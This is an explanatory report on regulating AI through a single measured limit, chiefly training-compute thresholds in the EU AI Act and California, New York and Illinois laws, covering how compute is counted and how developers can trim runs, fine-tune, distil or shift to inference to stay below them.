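# Regulating AI through a single limit: compute thresholds, chip controls, energy caps and licences, and how each is evaded

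## What a single-limit rule is and the four ways it fails

A single-limit rule is a regulation, such as a speed limit, whose duties or bans depend on one measured quantity. In AI governance, that quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

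Other rules and proposals put the limit on the error a model reaches in predicting text, the performance of exported chips, or the electricity a data centre draws. The reasons for these limits are much the same, and so are the ways around them.

### Why regulators want one number, and want it early

Governments worry about harm, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. Nobody can measure that harm before the model exists, and experts dispute the results of tests on finished models. So regulators use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the harm itself. The argument for compute is that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability, which tends to go with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

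The great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can predict before training whether it will apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, points out that different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but it gets test results only once the model exists and learns how widely people use the model only after release. A duty to guard the model against theft during training is useless if the developer learns only afterwards that the duty applied.

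Compute also leaves physical traces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest case: outsiders can detect large computing sites, suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, and anyone can count chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Few companies are at the top of the supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator who works at that end of the chain has a handful of companies to watch, rather than everyone who might misuse a model.

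### Thresholds, caps, licences and permits

Four kinds of rule can hang on the same number, and they differ in what happens to someone who wants to go past it.

A threshold is a value above which extra duties apply, but crossing it is legal. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to test the model and report serious incidents.

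A cap sets a maximum for each party or for all parties combined. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes proposals to ban AI development above a set amount of training compute, with narrow exceptions such as one for a multinational safety consortium.

Under a licensing rule, an official decides case by case whether someone may exceed the limit. The same article cites the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would require developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and get permission before training or deployment.

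Under a tradable permit scheme, the regulator caps the total amount of an activity allowed in a year, issues permits adding up to that amount, and lets firms buy and sell them. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes this for the compute used in high-stakes training runs, with developers that have stronger safeguards needing fewer permits for the same run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would apply the idea to the computation that models use to answer questions.

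### Goodhart's law

All four depend on the number still reflecting the harm once people know that the number matters. The economist Charles Goodhart gave a reason to doubt this in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. This was later popularized as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

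Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that this slogan covers. They use a simple model of a regulator who cares about a goal, sees only a proxy for it, and picks one cut-off on the proxy.

The regressional variant can occur without any bad behaviour. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then selecting cases with a high proxy also selects cases with a large error. A compute line, wherever it is set, will catch some big, harmless models and miss some small, dangerous ones, such as specialised models for biology. In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the observed range breaks down outside it, as might happen if a regulator extended today's link between compute and capability to runs a thousand times larger. The causal variant arises when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship. Manheim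 and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

In the adversarial variant, the one most people have in mind, other people act on the metric to serve their own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing further on the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between metric and goal takes extreme values. The distinction matters for AI rules because a limit that developers evade without harming anyone is only useless, while one that drives training to places where no inspector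 can go may leave the public worse off than no limit.

### Four failures

The variants of Goodhart's law classify failures by cause. A regulator defending a particular rule needs to know what has gone wrong with the number the rule limits, and four kinds of failure account for most cases.

The most obvious failure is miscounting, where the reported figure is wrong or two honest people would report different figures. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, while the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying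 them.

Substitution means getting the same result from an input the rule doesn't cover. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four routes: heavy fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, expansion of a smaller model into a larger one, and extra inference compute (the operations a trained model uses to produce answers). According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference.

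A single-limit rule can also fail through splitting or relocation. The developer breaks the activity into pieces that each fall under the limit, or moves it to where the limit does not apply. Christoph lists fragmented workloads among the main design problems for compute permits. Developers can relocate by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. Economists call the result leakage.

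Drift is a change over time in what a fixed number stands for, and it happens without anyone trying to evade the rule. The law-journal article cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models add the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the end would match a run of 1.6 × 10^27 at the start. Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler report that the amount a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a threshold that once covered only rich companies gradually covers smaller ones.

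Unlike drift, gaming is a deliberate change to the measured number that leaves the harm it stands for unchanged. Heim and Koessler make the same distinction when they call gains in algorithmic efficiency "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts." The two can look identical from outside, because a more efficient method lowers the compute figure whether a developer adopted it to save money or to stay under a threshold. A fair test is whether the developer would have done the same thing without the rule.

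The distinction matters because the failures need different remedies. Audits and penalties do nothing about drift, which can occur even when every developer reports honestly. Drift requires a procedure for revising the number, and people can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while falling prices, or evidence that models near the threshold are harmless, are reasons to raise it.

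Revising a rule did little to reduce gaming in the one simulation that bears directly on the question. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) modelled markets of 80 artificial firms that learned by trial and error how close to a legal line to operate. With a vague rule, 36.7% of firms ended up in a narrow band just inside the line. With a clear, machine-readable rule, 41.1% did. Letting the regulator move the line and change the audit rate in response to observed harm or crowding barely changed that share (40.9%). A design with unpredictable audit margins and a separate check on actual harm lowered it to 38.0% without a larger audit budget, and the check on harm accounted for most of the reduction in harm to consumers. The firms' payoffs were chosen by hand, so the percentages are no guide to any real industry, but the simulation does show that crowding at the line can persist despite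 frequent updates.

### Trimming a run to fit

To see where the crowding comes from, suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. Any run above the threshold incurs the same fixed compliance cost, however far above it is, while a run at or below the threshold incurs no extra cost.

Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in rented chips, on what they admit are optimistic assumptions. The planned run therefore costs $84 million, and trimming it to the line saves $14 million. Against that, the developer ends up with a slightly worse model. Write N(C) for the value of a model trained with C units of compute, minus the compute bill, with one unit equal to 10^26 FLOP. Trimming pays when

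compliance cost > N(1.2) − N(1.0).

The right-hand side is small. The developer chose 1.2 because that was the most profitable size, and near that size the last bit of compute brings in barely more than it costs, so giving it up reduces profit very little.

To put a figure on it, assume that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value. For 1.2 to be the best size, the value must then rise as $84 million times the natural logarithm of C. Trimming loses $15.3 million of value and saves $14 million of compute, for a net loss of $1.3 million. If compliance costs more than that, the developer trims. The same calculation for developers with other plans gives:

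| Planned run (FLOP) | Value lost by trimming to 10^26 | Compute bill saved | Net cost of trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $7.3 million | $7 million | $0.3 million |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $15.3 million | $14 million | $1.3 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $42.6 million | $35 million | $7.6 million |
| 2.0 × 10^26 | $97.0 million | $70 million | $27.0 million |

Now suppose compliance costs $5 million, a figure invented for the example. Every developer that planned a run between 1.0 and about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP cuts its run to 10^26 FLOP, and every developer with a larger plan pays and trains as planned. A chart of all training runs would show a cluster at or just under 10^26 and a gap above it. This is bunching, an unusual crowding of cases just on the favourable side of a regulatory threshold.

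This calculation depends on its assumptions. A company racing to have the best model on the market may value the last fifth of its compute far more than a smooth curve implies. A company that already runs a compliance department for another model saves little by staying under the limit. A leading laboratory whose runs are many times over the limit doesn't face the choice of whether to stay just below it.

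In this example, cutting compute by 17% removes all of the developer's duties but leaves the model nearly as capable as the one first planned. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to circumvent because using less of it makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. That is true of large cuts, but a cut this small makes little difference. *The California Report* notes a more general problem, which is that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp boundary. The developer can also recover the lost capability with inputs the rule doesn't count, so trimming and substitution work well together. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it in advance, but that also lets the developer aim just below the threshold.

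Other instruments create different incentives to evade. Under a cap, a developer cannot pay to exceed the limit, so one with a larger plan must shrink it, hide it or move it, and the pressure to evade is greatest on the developers with the biggest plans. Under a licence, a developer that crosses the limit faces delay and possible refusal as well as compliance costs. Tradable permits put a price on every unit of compute, which removes the sudden jump in cost among the runs that need permits, but there is still a jump at the threshold that determines which runs need them.

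### Five questions for any limit

Whatever quantity a proposal uses, the same five questions expose its weak points.

1. What is counted? A figure for "training compute" can include or leave out fine-tuning, synthetic data and abandoned test runs.
2. Who can check it? If only the developer knows the number, the developer decides whether the rule applies. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that self-determination of this kind can lead to "widespread null compliance."
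3. What is the cheapest way under it? In the toy example it was a $1.3 million trim. Elsewhere it may be a foreign data centre or a redesigned chip.
4. How fast does it drift? Drift affects enforcement as well as meaning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, finding hidden computing sites is the first part of an international agreement to break down, because a small site looks like any other building.
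5. What does it push people to do instead? A limit on training compute rewards efficient methods, which other developers can then copy, and it rewards shifting work to inference, where the existing thresholds do not reach.

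## Training-compute thresholds: what the laws count

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute from two numbers: N, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D, the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For most such models,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

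Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the European Union's systemic-risk threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American states use.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates the words of a very long input to one another.

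Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware they used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. One worked example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model would fall below the lower of the two European thresholds.

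### The thresholds and their status

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, appears in the Commission's guidelines and not in the AI Act itself. The Commission treats a model above it as general-purpose if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative, so a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is excluded because it does one narrow job, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission had suggested 10^22 in a working paper. It raised the figure after deciding that the law was not meant for the smallest models in its sample, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that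 the research group Epoch AI had by then identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level.

The Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, but the delays listed in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) concern "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category.

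In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three states have since put 10^26 into law, with almost identical wording. New York's act originally also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, and it had a separate test for models distilled from stronger ones. The legislature dropped both to bring the act closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A newer federal executive order creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier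 AI Systems*.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, indicative | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, a rebuttable presumption | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Same dates; no commitment to a new figure as of April 2026 |
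| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Close to California's, with the same revenue line, but incident reports within 72 hours | Final version signed March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
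| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit above $500 million revenue | Signed July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Tell the government about planned training, describe security for the model's weights, share results of adversarial tests | Revoked January 2025 |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

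The penalties differ widely. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's maximum is $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Illinois allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

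The revenue threshold in the state laws spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in rented chips, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a start-up with rich investors and few customers can pay for one. It would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework. The threshold also applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company has some months before the heavier duties apply.

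### Which operations go into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants providers to add up, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute used for each.

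Providers may leave out compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, and for auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the compute behind a stronger model whose outputs they distil, and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The 10^23 threshold uses a narrower count, which includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so one model can have two official totals.

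The three state laws are much less detailed. They count the original training run and, in the wording of *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". They do not mention synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining.

Suppose a developer spends 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining, 0.9 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data. (The figures are invented.)

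| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Stages that the state laws name | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| EU cumulative count, synthetic data kept private | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| EU cumulative count, synthetic data published | 8.9 × 10^24 |

Every row describes the same model, but only the third count puts it above the European threshold. As the guidelines are worded, this developer could get back under 10^25 by posting its synthetic data online. The Commission made this exemption because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the web.

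Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pretraining compute. First, the measured relationship between compute and performance is based on pretraining compute. Second, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. Third, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so including fine-tuning would require constant re-measurement. They also report, however, that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Including fine-tuning would not capture a gain of that size either, because it usually adds so little to the total. The second reason also holds only while later training stages use little compute. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, counting only pretraining would miss half the total.

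**Fine-tuning after release.** The EU treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model, so its compute total keeps growing and can cross the threshold after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

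A company that cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fallback threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fallback for a model with systemic risk as a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original developer had used 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it, the threshold based on the true figure would be ten times higher than the fallback, so the developer's secrecy would make the rule stricter for its customers.

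Under the California and New York laws, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold. This appears to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

**Number formats.** Many chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, and the state laws cover "integer or floating-point operations" without any adjustment. Switching to a less precise format therefore makes a training run faster and cheaper without lowering its count. However, a developer using the hardware method will report roughly half the true figure if it trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the chip's 16-bit speed.

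**Margin of error.** The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, 30% is about ten weeks of growth. They are right about a leading laboratory whose runs are several times over the threshold, but a company close to it may have all of the duties or none, depending on how it rounds its estimate. The definitions in the state laws don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

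### Who can check the figure

A European provider must estimate its total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate passes 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. It must also keep records of the computing resources it used, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect. The Commission can also classify an unreported model above the threshold and fine its provider, but only if it finds out about the model.

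Outsiders can rarely calculate training compute with the 6ND formula because they need the developer to publish N and D. Heim and Koessler point to cloud companies, which can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. This check is useful for rented chips but doesn't cover developers that use their own data centres. Chip-hour records also don't show how the customer divided the time between training one model, testing another and answering users' questions.

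American states do not require developers to publish their training compute. California's transparency report covers the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, but none of them has to include training compute. The outside audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* don't fill this gap, because only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, and a company that puts its own total at 9.8 × 10^25 operations does not qualify as one.

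From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention and requires its developer to investigate the risks. They argue that the results of that investigation, rather than the FLOP count, should decide which safeguards the model needs. Precautionary safeguards can start at the threshold if the developer may drop them once they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates are closer to the real concern, but consider them too late and too costly for a first filter. More training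 compute also costs more, so the filter mostly catches companies that can afford to comply.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's primer for policymakers, draws on it. Cohere builds and sells language models, so, like any developer who might have to comply, it has a stake in the outcome.

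The primer argues that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and capability an imperfect guide to risk. Developers can also improve a model by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it on instructions, giving it tools, letting it reason at length before it answers, and sometimes inventing a new architecture. Risk also depends on factors such as what was in the training data, who uses the model and for what, and how much work went into making it safe. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with ones that work well elsewhere, such as low birth weight in medicine, where the number has a direct and well-documented relationship to harm.

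Its main evidence against "more compute, more capability" is a set of small models that outperform large ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. But these comparisons measure size in parameters, and the laws count operations. Among the eight unnamed models in the Commission's guidelines, the one with the most parameters (3.8 billion) used the least compute, because its developer trained it on far fewer tokens than most of the others. With the token counts that their developers published, about 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B and 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B, the 6ND formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute, though it has only about a twenty-second of the parameters. The pair is still a counterexample, but both models are well below 10^25 FLOP, so it provides little evidence about whether the threshold separates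 the most capable models from the rest.

The primer also claimed in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the European threshold.

Some criticisms of compute thresholds are weaker when compute is only a filter. The complaint that harmless models will attract needless scrutiny loses most of its force in Europe, where a provider can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, though, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The states offer no such procedure, but a developer that is not large owes little more than a transparency report for a harmless model just over 10^26. The worry that thresholds distract from present-day harms is weaker still, because Heim and Koessler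 want most AI rules not to depend on training compute at all.

The state laws also use compute roughly as a filter should be used. A large developer that passes 10^26 must write a safety framework, in which it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the measures that follow. One could fairly object that this puts a great deal of trust in the developer, but that objection concerns what happens after the filter is applied.

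Cohere's complaint that nobody had defined how to count FLOP still holds in the United States, but the Commission has largely addressed it in its guidelines. The warning about gaming applies in both places. Heim and Koessler's reply that cutting compute weakens the model doesn't apply to the developer in the example above, whose total fell by 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP when it published a dataset, though the model didn't change.

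The hardest criticism to answer is that thresholds miss some dangerous models. A regulator can correct a false alarm by examining the model, but nobody has to examine a model that never reached the threshold, and better algorithms keep increasing the number of capable models below any fixed figure. Heim and Koessler concede the point and leave part of the job to other laws. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, provided it learns that the model is dangerous. California has no equivalent power. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

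## Getting the same capability from less counted compute

When Pistillo and Villalobos described their four ways around a compute threshold, Executive Order 14110 was still in force and did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. Legislators and the European Commission have since closed some of the gaps, but not all.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

A developer with a model just under the threshold can improve it by training it further on general data, instead of training a larger model from scratch and crossing the threshold. Further training would escape a law that counted only the original training run. The EU and the three American states have closed this gap for a developer working on its own model by adding later training to the original total.

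Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed a milder rule. Most fine-tuning uses very little compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to track. They would count fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. To cut the error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation, a developer must multiply compute by

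0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

Fine-tuning by a different company is harder to regulate. The European Commission sets the threshold for such companies at a third of the original training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. By the scaling law above, a third more compute cuts the error by about 4%, twice the change that Pistillo and Villalobos thought should count.

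The one-third rule can leave a model above 10^25 FLOP with nobody responsible for it. Suppose company A trains a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and an unrelated company B then adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 31% of A's compute. The resulting model has used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but A's model never crossed the threshold, and B is not a provider because it added less than a third. At Heim and Koessler's price for rented chips, B's share costs less than $2 million. The Commission could still argue that B changed the model significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would first have to learn what B had done.

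The state laws may have the same gap. On one reading of California's definition, as reproduced by AGORA, two companies that each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations can together produce a frontier model without either being a frontier developer. The law firm Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's act covers them, so the question seems unsettled.

The one-third rule is also awkward to enforce, because the original developer knows how much compute trained the model, while the modifier knows how much the modification used. A modifier that can't find out the original figure can use the fallback threshold. A provider can't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor, because the Commission treats work done on the provider's behalf as the provider's own. But the test doesn't add up the compute used by several unrelated companies that modify a model in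 turn. These problems matter little for now, because the Commission expects few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold.

### An operation of reinforcement learning buys more

European and American compute totals give an operation used for reinforcement learning the same weight as one used for pretraining. Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, argues that equal weighting understates what some models can do.

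Its main example is OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added reasoning training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Under the scaling law above, 10% more pretraining would have cut the prediction error by about 1.4%. Part of o1's gain came from its longer answers, so the comparison overstates the effect of the added training. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

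Both cases fall below one third, so a company that made the same improvement to someone else's model would not become a provider under the Commission's indicative test.

Total compute is also an unreliable measure of capability at the main threshold. A developer that spends 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining reports the same total as one that spends 9.0 × 10^24 on pretraining and 0.9 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, though the second model may be far better at reasoning. In principle, a regulator could count each reinforcement learning operation several times. Epoch AI doubts that anyone knows enough to set the weights, because the gain from reasoning training may depend on the quality of the underlying model and the reward model. The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models, although OpenAI researchers partly credited such a model for their gold-medal result at the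 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Enlarging a smaller model

In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger model, then trains the larger model. It learns faster because it doesn't start from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at 20% to 76%. The top figure is for an image model, and the best language-model result in the same study was about 60%.

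The Commission counts the compute used for the later training as well as for the smaller model, but it doesn't adjust for the compute that expansion saves. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model trained with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP can match one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or lower them further to allow for the largest savings.

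This rule seems hard to defend because expansion is only one of many efficient training methods. A lower threshold for expansion alone gives developers a reason to choose another method, or to call what they did something else. The regulator would need the training records to determine which method they used.

### Distillation and the uncounted teacher

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can save more. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this way cuts compute by up to a factor of ten, but some of their evidence shows only how much smaller students are than their teachers, not how much compute the students would have needed without a teacher. Their one chart comparing distilled and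 ordinary language models of equal performance shows a saving of at most 60%, or a factor of 2.5.

A full count would include the compute for training the teacher, running it and training the student. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training and counts running it only if the outputs stay private. Running the teacher can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which learned partly from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it calls this an extreme case. A developer that buys outputs from another company can only guess how many operations they took unless the seller reveals the size of its model, so the Commission would have to contact the seller to verify the figure.

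According to the legal-news site JD Supra, the distillation test that New York dropped applied if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the main threshold. The test was close to Pistillo and Villalobos's recommendation to cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. Their alternative is a threshold ten times lower for all reused models, which would also cover students whose teachers are below the main threshold. Either rule works if one company owns both models and keeps honest records, but works badly if a developer secretly copies answers from a rival's service or trains on web pages without knowing that a model wrote them.

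Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. This would avoid only some of California's requirements. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, so a student below 10^26 operations doesn't need one.

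The EU AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly. The Commission's guidelines support this for models used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product to others. It is debatable whether training a student model counts as such a process.

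### Paying at inference instead

A developer can also keep the same model and use more compute for each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Beyond that, performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times as much inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, probably because a program can check many such answers automatically, so only one attempt in thousands has to be right.

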